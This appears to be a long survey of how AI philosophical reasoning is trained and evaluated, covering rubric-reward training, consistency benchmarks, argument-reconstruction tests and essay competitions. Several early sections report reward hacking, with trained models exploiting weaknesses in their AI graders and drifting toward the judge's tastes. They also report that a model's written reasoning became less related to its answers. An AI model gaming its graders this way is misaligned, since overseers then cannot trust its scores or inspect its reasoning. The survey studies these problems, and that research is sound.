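Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did ask experts to check the results of training, but on research plans rather than philosophical arguments. An AI model extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. Another model, Qwen3-30B, wrote plans for reaching the goals, and an unchanged copy of it graded the plans using the rubrics, which the model writing the plans was not given. Plans of more than 750 words were penalized, because without a limit they had become much longer.

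Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training. They usually found the trained model's plan sounder, but found it clearer in only 43.7% of comparisons and more feasible in only 36.4%. The grader's scores did not reflect these weaknesses. Its efficiency scores rose during training, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell.

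After about 120 steps, the grader's overall scores also kept rising without a matching improvement in Claude's, and the plans began to fill with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts never saw plans from later in training. Their result suggests that training on an imperfect grader's scores can help if someone stops it in time. They relied on a stronger grader to decide when to stop, and they point out that developers of the most capable models don't have one and would need human experts.

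No one appears to have published an experiment in which philosophers compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained on scores for philosophical arguments.

### The dispute over optimizing for plausibility

Wei Dai has warned against training AI to give philosophical answers that people find plausible. He thinks this would make it even harder to tell whether the AI was competent, because it would produce convincing answers either way. People can also find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on where they start, as the differences between analytic, continental and non-Western traditions suggest. Dai would prefer to train AI in some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be competent, and use plausibility only to test for errors.

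Critics reply that the other ways mostly select for plausibility too. A model that imitates human philosophers learns from texts whose authors kept the ideas that seemed good to them. Consistency checks reward one kind of plausibility. Developers could perhaps put a model in situations where good philosophy helps it achieve something else, but nobody knows what those situations would be. On this view, the main danger comes from a gap in ability between the writer and the judge. People already select their own ideas by how good they seem, but there is usually no such gap when the writer and the judge are the same person.

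Some of the experiments support Dai's warning. The model that deceived GPT-4.1 ranked above much stronger models on a public test, and anyone who took consistency as a sign of sound moral judgement would have thought Gemma had improved. But Mahmoud and colleagues found the damage by removing the rubrics, and Goel and colleagues found it by using a different grader. Both results support Dai's idea of keeping one test out of training, though such a test fails if it shares the training grader's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

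The experiments also suggest that a writer can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge is as capable as the writer or more so. Gemma was both writer and judge, yet its style drifted towards what the judge slightly preferred. The model that fooled GPT-4.1 was weaker than GPT-4.1. Training gives a writer many thousands of attempts and reinforces whatever scores well, which can make up for a lack of ability. A better judge does help, though. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger of their judges, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

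None of these experiments tests Dai's claim that people's starting points determine which philosophies they find plausible. They also cannot show whether training for plausibility moves answers to open questions closer to the truth or further from it.

### Capability and disposition

According to Carlsmith, developers need AI systems that can do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection (capability) and that actually do it (disposition). He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability eventually, so he worries more about disposition. Bentham's Bulldog is also optimistic about capability, partly because AI could presumably imitate whatever lets humans know things about philosophy.

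In the Gemma experiment, training seems to have changed the model's disposition more than its capability. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples in its prompt, it changed its verdict in only 2.1% of the reordered dilemmas, so it could already answer consistently. Making it question a premise was much harder than making it decisive. With the same examples, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies to requests for advice.

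Carlsmith thinks the right disposition may be especially hard to train in philosophy, because philosophers never get the kind of feedback forecasters get. Nobody can check a forecast about the distant future today, but researchers can practise on short-term forecasts and see which methods work. He suggests training on excellent examples of people applying their concepts to new cases, and having the best human judges assess work they couldn't have written.

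He also suggests examining how a model reaches its conclusions, which would help when an answer is persuasive but the reasoning behind it is poor. Training on a grader's scores might make that reasoning harder to examine. In the main Gemma run, the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the reasoning it wrote beforehand fell by 35%, while in the run that trained the reasoning as well, it rose by 4%. Shared wording is only a rough sign that an answer follows from the reasoning.

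## Tests of consistency and of questions that can be checked

The methods described so far all depend on a grader's opinion of a philosophical argument. Graders can disagree, react to tone or reward a model for exploiting their weaknesses, so researchers have looked for tests that don't require anyone to judge whether a philosophical answer is good.

### Checking whether answers fit together

Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) to check whether a model's views are logically compatible. They ask separate copies of the model to give probabilities or rank options by preference, then compare the replies. Using separate copies prevents the model from adjusting one reply to fit another.

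Oesterheld's *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* gives an example based on Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only the closed box is good news because it means the predictor has almost certainly put $1 million in it. A model should therefore be at least as confident that taking one box is right as it is that the theory is right. A program can check this without assuming an answer to Newcomb's problem.

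The check assumes that the theory recommends taking one box. Oesterheld takes this for granted, but some philosophers dispute it. A faulty constraint would penalize a model for reasoning correctly, so someone still has to check the constraints, even if nobody has to judge the answers. For ACCoRD, models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline screened them. Cooper and colleagues approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards their Conceptual Reasoning Index.

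A perfectly consistent model would score 100. In August 2026 the best models scored well below that, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain when any model would reach it.

Exact consistency is rare even on factual questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the probabilities that models gave to pairs of claims, and to one claim assuming the other was true. In each of the three subjects it covered, no model's probabilities were exactly consistent for more than 0.21% of the pairs. But the errors were small. For a typical model, removing them meant changing each probability by about 1.5 percentage points on the locations of cities, 5.2 on the uses of medicines and 6.2 on the definitions of words.

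A test that only counts exact matches would therefore fail almost everything. *JevBench* (2026) instead measures the size of the violation. In a series of claims ordered from strongest to weakest, it takes the largest amount by which a stronger claim's probability exceeds a weaker one's. If a model gave 0.52 to "A and B" and 0.50 to A, the violation would be only 0.02.

### Constant answers and fanatics

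A model can pass many consistency tests without reasoning about the claims. If it gives two claims the probabilities p and q, the probability that both are true must be at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. The probability that at least one is true must be at least the larger of p and q and at most p + q. A model that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies all four limits.

To catch it, a test needs claims that exclude one another. The table below uses three of the four positions on free will from the earlier worked example. Only one of them can be true. The claim "People have free will" is true if either of the first two is true. All the probabilities are invented.

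| | Always answers 0.5 | Fanatic | Careful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free either way | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Free only without determinism | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Unfree either way | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| People have free will | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| "Free either way" is no more probable than "people have free will" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The three positions add up to no more than 1 | Fail (1.50) | Pass (1.00) | Pass (0.88) |
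| The first two positions add up to "people have free will" | Fail (1.00) | Pass (1.00) | Fail (0.80) |

The first test is the usual one for "A and B", because "free either way" means that people have free will and would have it even if determinism were true. The constant answer passes this test but fails the other two. The fanatic passes all three, as would a fanatic certain that people are unfree either way. Anyone who treats one complete and coherent set of answers as certain satisfies every law of probability, whatever those answers are. The careful model has the most sensible opinions in the table but fails a test by 0.03.

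Cooper and colleagues' announcement of the index doesn't describe any safeguard against constant answers. The index sets zero at the level of random guessing, but a constant answer isn't random. ACCoRD would detect the constant 0.5 if its 18 types include tests like the second or third in the table, but no test of this kind can detect the fanatic.

### Whether consistent models judge arguments better

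Consistency might still be a useful sign of good reasoning if models that reason well also tend to be more consistent. Oesterheld tested this with LMCA's critiques. He made 398 rewrites that changed the wording slightly but kept the argument, and asked models to rate the originals and the rewrites 20 to 40 times each.

If a model gives a critique an average score of x and its rewrite an average of y, over n ratings each, his measure of inconsistency is

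((x − y)² − (v₁ + v₂)/n) / V,

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two sets of ratings. Subtracting (v₁ + v₂)/n allows for the difference that chance alone would produce. V is the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset, and dividing by it deals with constant answers. A model that gives every critique nearly the same score has a very small V, so it gets no advantage from rating a critique and its rewrite alike.

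Oesterheld points out that a model could exploit this correction by giving many scores of 0 and 1, which raises V. A judge that gave 1 to every long critique and 0 to every short one would look very consistent, because slight changes of wording would rarely affect its scores, even though it ignored the arguments.

Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and errors in ranking critiques was 0.38. This excludes one extremely inconsistent model, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.19. GPT-4.1 nano was among the most consistent models, even though it did no better than chance at ranking LMCA's critiques.

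General ability may explain much of this correlation. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between 15 AI benchmarks, so models that do well on one usually do well on the others. A commenter on Oesterheld's post also thought general ability was distorting the results.

His second experiment avoids this problem by using a single model, GPT-5 nano, with 116 randomly chosen combinations of prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary). The correlation was 0.24, which is unlikely to be due to chance but means that consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranking errors. With an older model, Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03. Choosing the most consistent prompt would therefore be a poor way to find the best judge.

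These results fit what happened to Gemma, which became more consistent in training without becoming a better judge of moral questions. Even *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, accepts that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty.

### Questions with right answers in a disputed field

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, but all sides can accept the answers to some questions about it, such as what each decision theory recommends. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Under causal decision theory, only what the choice can cause matters. The money is already in the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one,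 and the theory recommends taking both.

The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench) uses multiple-choice questions about situations like this, in which someone has predicted the agent's behaviour or the agent deals with near-copies of itself. Of its 537 questions, 407 have right answers. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Emery Cooper independently checked them all.

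Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right, so it missed about eight. According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40%. A model that knew some of the answers and guessed the rest would need to know about 97% of them to score 98%. The test is therefore of little use for comparing the best models, though it would still identify one that didn't understand the theories.

The other 130 questions are about attitudes, for example whether a model recommends taking one box. They have no right answers and don't affect the score, but Epoch AI's data include how often each model's answers match evidential decision theory. These questions most resemble the open ones that divide philosophers. A model could get every scored question right and still have no good reason for choosing between the theories.

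### Reconstructing a published argument

Another kind of test checks whether a model can identify the parts of an argument that a philosopher has made. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave models either the premises or the conclusion and asked for the other part.

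One argument is about a machine that would give you a life of maximum pleasure cut off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, the argument goes, refusing to use the machine would be irrational. Refusing isn't irrational, so pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. A model can work out this conclusion without agreeing with it, and the grader doesn't have to decide whether it is true.

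Kierans and colleagues used an AI judge to compare each reply with the reference argument, and combined two measures into a single score, F1. Precision, P, is the share of the model's claims that match the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference claims that the model found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If a model lists four conclusions and only one matches the single reference conclusion, P is 0.25, R is 1 and F1 is 0.4. Unlike MoReBench's checklists, F1 penalizes a model for listing everything that might be relevant.

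Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, but they lost many of their points because of the format. Models often gave several conclusions when the reference had one. They also split claims such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, and the judge could not match either half to the full claim. When Kierans and colleagues told models how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

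Removing the encyclopedia passage from the questions about conclusions barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them. Many of these arguments were apparently in the models' training data, so a high score may reflect recall of famous arguments more than an ability to follow new ones.

The test also depends on graders more than it first seems to. One model wrote the reference arguments, one person reviewed them, and the AI judge agreed moderately with a human rater (Cohen's kappa of 0.52). No human philosophers took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

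### Defending a view under questioning

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested whether models could defend their own views. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified the main argument for each verdict and asked the standard critical questions for that kind of argument. For an argument from consequences, these include how likely the consequences are and whether other consequences support the opposite verdict. A model could do well with either utilitarian or Kantian arguments if it answered the questions about them.

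Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the replies on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. A reply failed if it got the lowest of three marks on any criterion. Henselmans and colleagues ran the test separately on the reasoning each model produced before its verdict and on the justification it gave to the user. The two judges produced 6,778 sets of scores.

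Only 18.2% of the sets of scores included a failure, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of these. GPT-5.4 failed 1.0% of the time, Llama 3.3 50.6% and Sonnet 4.6 54.8%. In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, partly because most models rarely failed. On the defences by Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, where failures were common, the judges disagreed in about 30% of cases.

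In failing defences, models rarely contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument (2.1% of cases). Far more often, they qualified a claim after someone challenged it. Words like "may", "might" and "perhaps" appeared 13.4 times per 1,000 words in defences with weak support, compared with 8.8 in the others. The weakly supported defences were about as long as the strongest ones.

Some of these qualifications may have been good philosophy. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric records whether a model narrowed its claim, but not whether it was right to. Tone may also have affected the marks, since of the judges Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, Sonnet 4.6 had the most one-sided preference for confident wording. A model could therefore improve its score by refusing to give way even when the questions had exposed a real weakness, so this test is more likely to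 reward overreach than blandness.

The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justifications they gave to users, possibly because they could see both texts when defending the reasoning but only the justification when defending the justification. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model used a different kind of argument in its reasoning than in its justification. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Someone who grades only the final answer may therefore be grading an argument that played little part in reaching the verdict.

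A model can also defend a view well without holding it consistently. Henselmans and colleagues cite their own related work, in which the same models failed coherence tests when they had to make moral decisions as agents.

### Judging reasonableness instead of verdicts

Most tests of moral reasoning still compare a model's verdicts with someone else's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers and found that 52 used a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or crowd workers. Only 28 tested consistency, and 10 considered whether verdicts were reasonable even if they didn't match the reference.

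Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is usually no correct verdict for a model to match. Combining many people's views doesn't solve this, because the combined views can be inconsistent. Suppose Ann thinks that determinism is true and that it rules out free will. Ben accepts only the first claim, and Cara accepts only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but only Ann accepts both. A model trained to match the majority on every question would contradict itself by accepting each claim while denying that both are true.

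They propose asking the same of models as people ask of one another. On Snoswell and colleagues' account, a reasonable agent

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- can give adequate reasons for them
- treats morally similar situations alike
- makes reasonable mistakes when it goes wrong.

This standard catches some failures that consistency tests miss. The fanatic about free will treats similar cases alike but would struggle to give adequate reasons for being certain, and the model that answers 0.5 to everything has no reasons to give. However, someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate, so the standard brings back the graders that consistency tests were meant to avoid. It may also exclude few verdicts about free will, since serious philosophers defend all the main positions. Grades would then depend mostly on whether the reasons are adequate,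 which is close to what LMCA's raters already judge.

### What the combined index can predict

The ACCoRD and DTBench benchmarks each count for 20% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and LMCA counts for the other 60%. The ceiling is 100, or very nearly, for ACCoRD and DTBench and 85 for LMCA, so the estimated ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August 2026, at 73.6, but scores had been rising steadily and Cooper and colleagues add new models to a public leaderboard, so that score is probably no longer the highest.

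A model can have a high index score and poor consistency because of how the parts are weighted. A gain of 10 points on ACCoRD adds only 2 points to the index, about the same as the margin of error on Opus 5's score. In principle, a model that reached the ceiling on the other two parts could score 73.6 with only 13 on ACCoRD. For people who care about consistency, the ACCoRD score is worth looking at separately.

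None of the three parts requires a model to answer an open question in its own words. In LMCA it rates critiques written by people and models, in ACCoRD it gives probabilities or preferences, and in DTBench it chooses from a list. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of how well models argue. For now, a model could do well on the index and still give users the bland answer about free will.

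The tests also do part of the model's task, since DTBench supplies the options and LMCA supplies the critique. Someone answering an open philosophical question has to decide which arguments matter before weighing them. Snoswell and colleagues make a similar complaint about moral dilemmas that come with all the relevant facts already picked out, and Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Discerning What Matters* that such tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning.

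The index might still predict the quality of a model's answers, because judging arguments and avoiding contradictions are probably useful for writing about philosophy. But Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE's comparisons of research proposals, which is a reason for doubt. The most direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would be to have philosophers grade answers without knowing which model wrote them, and then to check whether the index predicts their grades among models of similar general ability.

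## How philosophers judge whole AI-written essays

A complete essay tests whether the writer can find something worth saying, choose which objections to answer, and keep the parts consistent. Rating a single argument does not test these abilities. Philosophers have examined AI-written philosophy since the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but they have rarely graded it in a way that allows a fair comparison with human work.

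### Telling Dennett from a model

An early test, from 2023, used answers to questions instead of essays. The researchers gave GPT-3 further training on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best. Participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

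Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from among a language model's answers 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. Someone who recognised Dennett's answer to 39% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, but 98 ordinary research participants were close to chance at telling the model from a human philosopher.

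The participants were judging who wrote an answer, not how good it was. An expert might recognise Dennett's answer by a favourite turn of phrase even if the model's argument was better, or mistake the model's answer for his because it imitated his style well, even if its argument was poor. The model was also trained on Dennett's books, so he deserves some of the credit for its best answers.

### Too neutral and too servile

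Philosophers were less impressed with models as aids to their own thinking. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments for 30 to 60 minutes each. Those who had hardly used a language model tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some thought models were useful for teaching undergraduates or learning the basics of a topic, but none thought a model could reliably help with serious philosophical thinking.

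Interviewees called the models "bland", "boring" and "cowardly". They complained that the models presented every side of a question without reaching a judgement, and gave answers too abstract to be interesting. They also found the models servile. Several interviewees could easily talk a model into contradicting itself. When they pointed out a problem, the model apologised at length and offered a correction that sounded convincing but didn't fix it.

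These complaints are related, since a model that gives in to every objection can't keep a position for long. The philosophers also wanted a partner that would listen charitably, take intellectual risks and ask questions of its own, especially when they hadn't yet worked out what their problem was. One compared talking to a model to conducting an interview.

The models in these interviews are now several generations old, and Ye and colleagues didn't ask anyone to score an answer. Their findings still help in deciding what to grade. A finished essay can show whether a model takes a position, but not whether it would abandon that position at the first objection. Judges would have to question the model to find that out.

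### What lay readers approve of

In 2025 researchers compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who read both rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

That result shows how people see the advice, which matters if they are likely to follow it. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons better than Appiah. Readers may approve of advice because it is kind, well organised or close to what they already thought. Suppose someone asks whether to report a brother who is cheating on his taxes. "Talk to him honestly, and be true to your values" would offend almost nobody, so it might get a good average rating. An argument that loyalty does or doesn't excuse silence would annoy many readers who disagreed. A philosopher would check whether the reasons given support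 the advice and whether it overlooks a serious objection, which most lay readers haven't been trained to do.

AI judges can predict popular taste in whole essays fairly well. The blogger philosophybear had two Claude models rank book reviews, and the average of their rankings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with readers' rankings across 57 reviews. But philosophybear uses "quality" to mean what people generally regard as good, and distinguishes it from "true quality", an essay's real intellectual and aesthetic value. So a judge could match readers' rankings closely and still be a poor judge of philosophy.

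### The AI Philosophy Competition

In a competition organised in 2026 by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, professional philosophers judge whole essays. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to write most of each essay, though people could give it some guidance, and entrants had to explain in a methodology report how they had produced it. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

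The organisers named twelve judges and promised more. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Matthew Mandelkern and Daniel Greco. On Mandelkern's theory, a good guess balances informativeness against plausibility. Greco has looked for philosophical blunders on behalf of AI companies. The organisers don't specify in the announcement how the judges should weigh originality against soundness, so judges might disagree about whether an ambitious essay with a gap in its argument is better than a careful essay that makes one small point.

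The competition has no human-written essays for comparison. The judges can say which entries are best, and their reports could show what the essays get wrong. They have all read many human papers, so they can also say whether an essay would deserve publication. But they would be comparing it with papers they remember, and they know that AI wrote it. A judge who expected nonsense might be too impressed by a competent essay, while one who dislikes the idea of AI-written philosophy might look harder for faults. Mixing in unpublished human essays of similar length, without telling the judges which were which, would have given a much better comparison.

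The winning essays will also show what AI can do when people select from its work, not what it usually does. Suppose a model writes an excellent essay once in 100 attempts. A user who asks for one essay has a 99% chance of getting something worse. An entrant who generates 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one excellent essay, and someone with good judgement can find and submit it. The methodology reports should help if entrants say how many drafts they threw away.

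Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the judges good but notes that the panel leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. In formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, part of an essay may consist of proofs that a reader can check. A prize for such an essay would be weak evidence of how well AI interprets Kant or argues about abortion.

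Every entry needs a "human custodian" who gives a real name and email address. Weinberg received an objection to this rule from an AI agent calling itself Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but had no human to submit it. Clips accepted that somebody has to be responsible for the prize money, but argued that the results would show only what AI does "when a human vouches". Weinberg wondered whether the message was a prank. The objection is fair even if it was, because a person willing to vouch for an essay has probably decided that it is good enough to enter.

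### The Sanders Prize

A newer competition allows some comparison with human work. In December 2026 the Marc Sanders Foundation, which funds several philosophy prizes, announced two prizes in philosophy of mind for 2027. As Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, the traditional prize forbids AI assistance, and a one-time pilot prize permits it. Each is worth $20,000, up from the usual $5,000, and entries for both are due at the end of February.

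Entrants for the pilot prize may use AI but don't have to. They must remove anything from the essay that would reveal who wrote it, whether AI helped or which model they used, so a judge can't be sure that AI played any part in it. The organisers trust entrants to disclose their use of AI and their prompts, and could later compare the judges' opinions of assisted and unassisted entries.

Weinberg thinks one aim is to compare philosophers who work with today's AI with those who work without it. Comparing the two winning essays would be a poor way to do this. The best of 200 entries will usually be better than the best of 50, even if the entries are equally good on average. Authors also choose which prize to enter, so the stronger philosophers may mostly enter one of the two competitions. It would be fairer to have the same judges score a mixed pile of entries from both.

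Even then, the scores would measure what people and AI produce together. The rules count as assistance any AI contribution to an argument, distinction, objection or piece of evidence, and any substantial help with the writing. One entrant might have used a model to find a single objection, while another let it write nearly everything. The Sanders Prize can therefore show whether AI helps philosophers, while the AI Philosophy Competition is better suited to showing what AI can write with little help from them.

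### Ranking one AI idea among three from an encyclopedia

Pfau's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, proposes another test, which compares AI and human ideas directly. The plan was to recruit three judges in late 2025 who had philosophy degrees or were studying for one. Each would read summaries, less than a page long, of one original AI idea and three unfamiliar ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, then rank the four by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of them. The AI would pass with a judge if its idea ranked third or better, and would pass the test if it passed with two of the three judges.

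Suppose the AI idea is exactly as good as the others. It then has a one in four chance of coming last, so the probability of passing with any one judge, p, is 0.75. If the judges' verdicts are independent, the probability that at least two of them pass it is

3p² − 2p³,

which is about 0.84. An AI that matches the encyclopedia would therefore fail about one time in six.

A larger problem is that worse ideas could often pass. Pfau roughly calculated that an idea from a model of that period had a 60% chance of passing. His calculation implies that it would beat a single encyclopedia idea about a quarter of the time. He thought the 60% figure was too high. One reason is that the calculation treats the three comparisons as independent, although an idea that loses to one rival is probably weak and likely to lose to the others. If the quality of both kinds of idea follows a bell curve with the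 same spread, the chance of passing falls to about 44%, which is still high for an idea that usually loses.

In mid-December 2025, before the test, traders put the chance of a pass at 16%. If the three judges decide independently, this implies about a 25% chance of passing with each one. The traders may have doubted the AI's originality as well as its quality, because it would fail automatically if it produced only ideas already in print.

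Commenters raised problems with the human side of the test. If Pfau chose the encyclopedia ideas, he could make the test too easy by picking dull ones, so he changed the rules to have each judge choose and summarise ideas for the next judge. Another commenter warned that people's standards rise as they learn more philosophy. A student new to an idea may be impressed by it without seeing why specialists rejected it. The encyclopedia's ideas have usually survived years of criticism from specialists, but a judge can't see that in a one-page summary. Whatever the result, three such rankings would be weak evidence about whether AI could produce philosophy that lasts.

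### A system that writes commentaries

The cheapest way to grade whole essays is to have AI do it. Takeshita and Matsuda (2026), in *AI哲学者* ("AI Philosopher"), describe a system that reads a philosophy paper and writes a commentary on it of about 3,000 to 4,000 words. It works in four stages:

1. It proposes five ideas for a commentary and selects the best.
2. It plans what each paragraph will do.
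3. It writes a topic sentence and notes for each paragraph.
4. It writes the full text.

At every stage the model drafts something, evaluates the draft and revises it once. A commentary cost about $1 with GPT-5.2.

Takeshita and Matsuda tested the system on a paper of their own so they could assess the results in detail. The paper is about intuition pumps, Dennett's term for thought experiments designed to draw out an intuition. Some are deceptive because small changes to the story lead people to conflicting intuitions. The paper argues that philosophers shouldn't abandon these cases but should find ways to decide which intuition to trust, perhaps by consulting AI systems or combining many people's intuitions.

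In one commentary, the system objected that neither method yet explains why the chosen intuition deserves more authority than its rivals. It added that it wasn't rejecting the approach, only clarifying what its defenders still had to show. The objection is far more specific than a bland answer, and it criticizes the paper by its own standard. It is also fairly safe, because few new proposals come with a complete justification.

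Three OpenAI models each wrote five commentaries. GPT-5.2 graded them out of 100 with a rubric for philosophy papers that gives the most weight to the strength and clarity of the argument, followed by understanding and originality. Its own commentaries scored highest, with an average above 85. To check whether GPT-5.2 was favouring its own work, Takeshita and Matsuda also had the commentaries graded by GPT-5, which gave GPT-5.2's the highest average too. That makes simple favouritism unlikely, but two models from the same company may well have similar biases. A score of 85 is also hard to interpret, because neither model graded any human commentaries.

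The two philosophers' own assessment was more mixed. They found the summaries of their paper hard to distinguish from a human researcher's. They thought the criticism was well organised and clearly identified weaknesses, but sometimes lacked depth. They plan to have reviewers assess the commentaries without knowing that AI wrote them.

In all five runs, GPT-5.2 criticised the paper's reasoning, and its ideas were similar each time. GPT-5-mini scored lower, but its commentaries were more varied. A judge that grades one commentary at a time can give high marks for originality to five versions of the same idea. Anyone who hopes, as Takeshita and Matsuda do, that AI will explore neglected positions would need to grade the whole set as well as each commentary.

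### Whether graders should know who wrote an essay

These tests all raise the question of what judges should know about the author. Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped run the Dennett test, argues that human authorship is itself a reason to take a text seriously. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length. An article gives evidence for a view, but readers also need evidence about how good that evidence is, because they don't have time to check everything. A respected journal's name provides some, and knowing that an expert wrote the text provides more. Schwitzgebel thinks this would hold even if an AI had produced exactly the same words.

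He gives two main reasons. First, experts currently think better than language models, and experts' word choices reflect distinctions they may not consciously notice. Second, someone who reads and approves a model's text thinks less actively than someone who has to find the words. He concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, although he doesn't oppose every use of AI in research.

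A simple calculation shows when this kind of evidence matters. Suppose 30% of papers by human experts are worth studying, compared with 5% of papers by AI. A reader who skims forms a favourable impression of 80% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones. A reader who reads very carefully forms a favourable impression of 99% of the good papers and 1% of the bad ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

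| Author | Chance the paper is good, before reading | After a favourable skim | After a favourable careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 30% | 63% | 98% |
| AI | 5% | 17% | 84% |

The author's identity matters a great deal after a skim but much less after a careful reading, so Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest for a reader deciding what to open. This is a problem for journals because editors can't read every submission carefully. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals.

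Readers of Daily Nous argued about how much this evidence still matters once a paper has passed peer review. Dale Miller replied that publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of a paper's value that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Another commenter answered that papers in top journals vary a lot in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any referee. Miller accepted this for authors whose work he knows, but he saw no clear reason to prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI. Referees and examiners often disagree, so even a favourable review falls well short of the careful reading in the table.

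The argument becomes circular when it is used to measure how good AI philosophy is. The 5% figure in the table can't come from graders who lower their marks when they learn that AI wrote the text. If they do that because AI essays tend to be worse, their marks will make AI essays look worse however good the essays are. Only grades from people who don't know who wrote the essays can show how much weight authorship deserves, and these grades can also show when that weight changes as models improve.

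In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom imagines experts comparing two versions of a paper, one written with AI and one without, and defines the better version as the one they judge better without knowing which is which. He thinks that if AI would improve a paper, not using it is bad scholarship unless using it has other drawbacks, just as choosing the second-best statistical test would be. Some philosophers replied that philosophy is more like a conversation or a game, and one compared using AI to looking up the answer to a word puzzle. Kaufman (2026) also rejects playing down the use of AI by comparing it to a spell-checker. If the point of philosophy is to think something through with other people, a blind grade doesn't measure how well an essay does that. But it can still show whether the essay makes a good case for its conclusion, which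 is what a reader who wants help with a question needs to know.

Academic philosophy already hides authors' names for a similar reason. Journals have moved from hiding names only from referees to hiding them from editors too, probably to stop anything except quality from affecting decisions, as an article on Daily Nous suggests. As Schwitzgebel says, an author's reputation is evidence of quality, so these journals are deliberately ignoring some evidence to be fair. They could treat AI authorship the same way, at least for papers that reach a referee.

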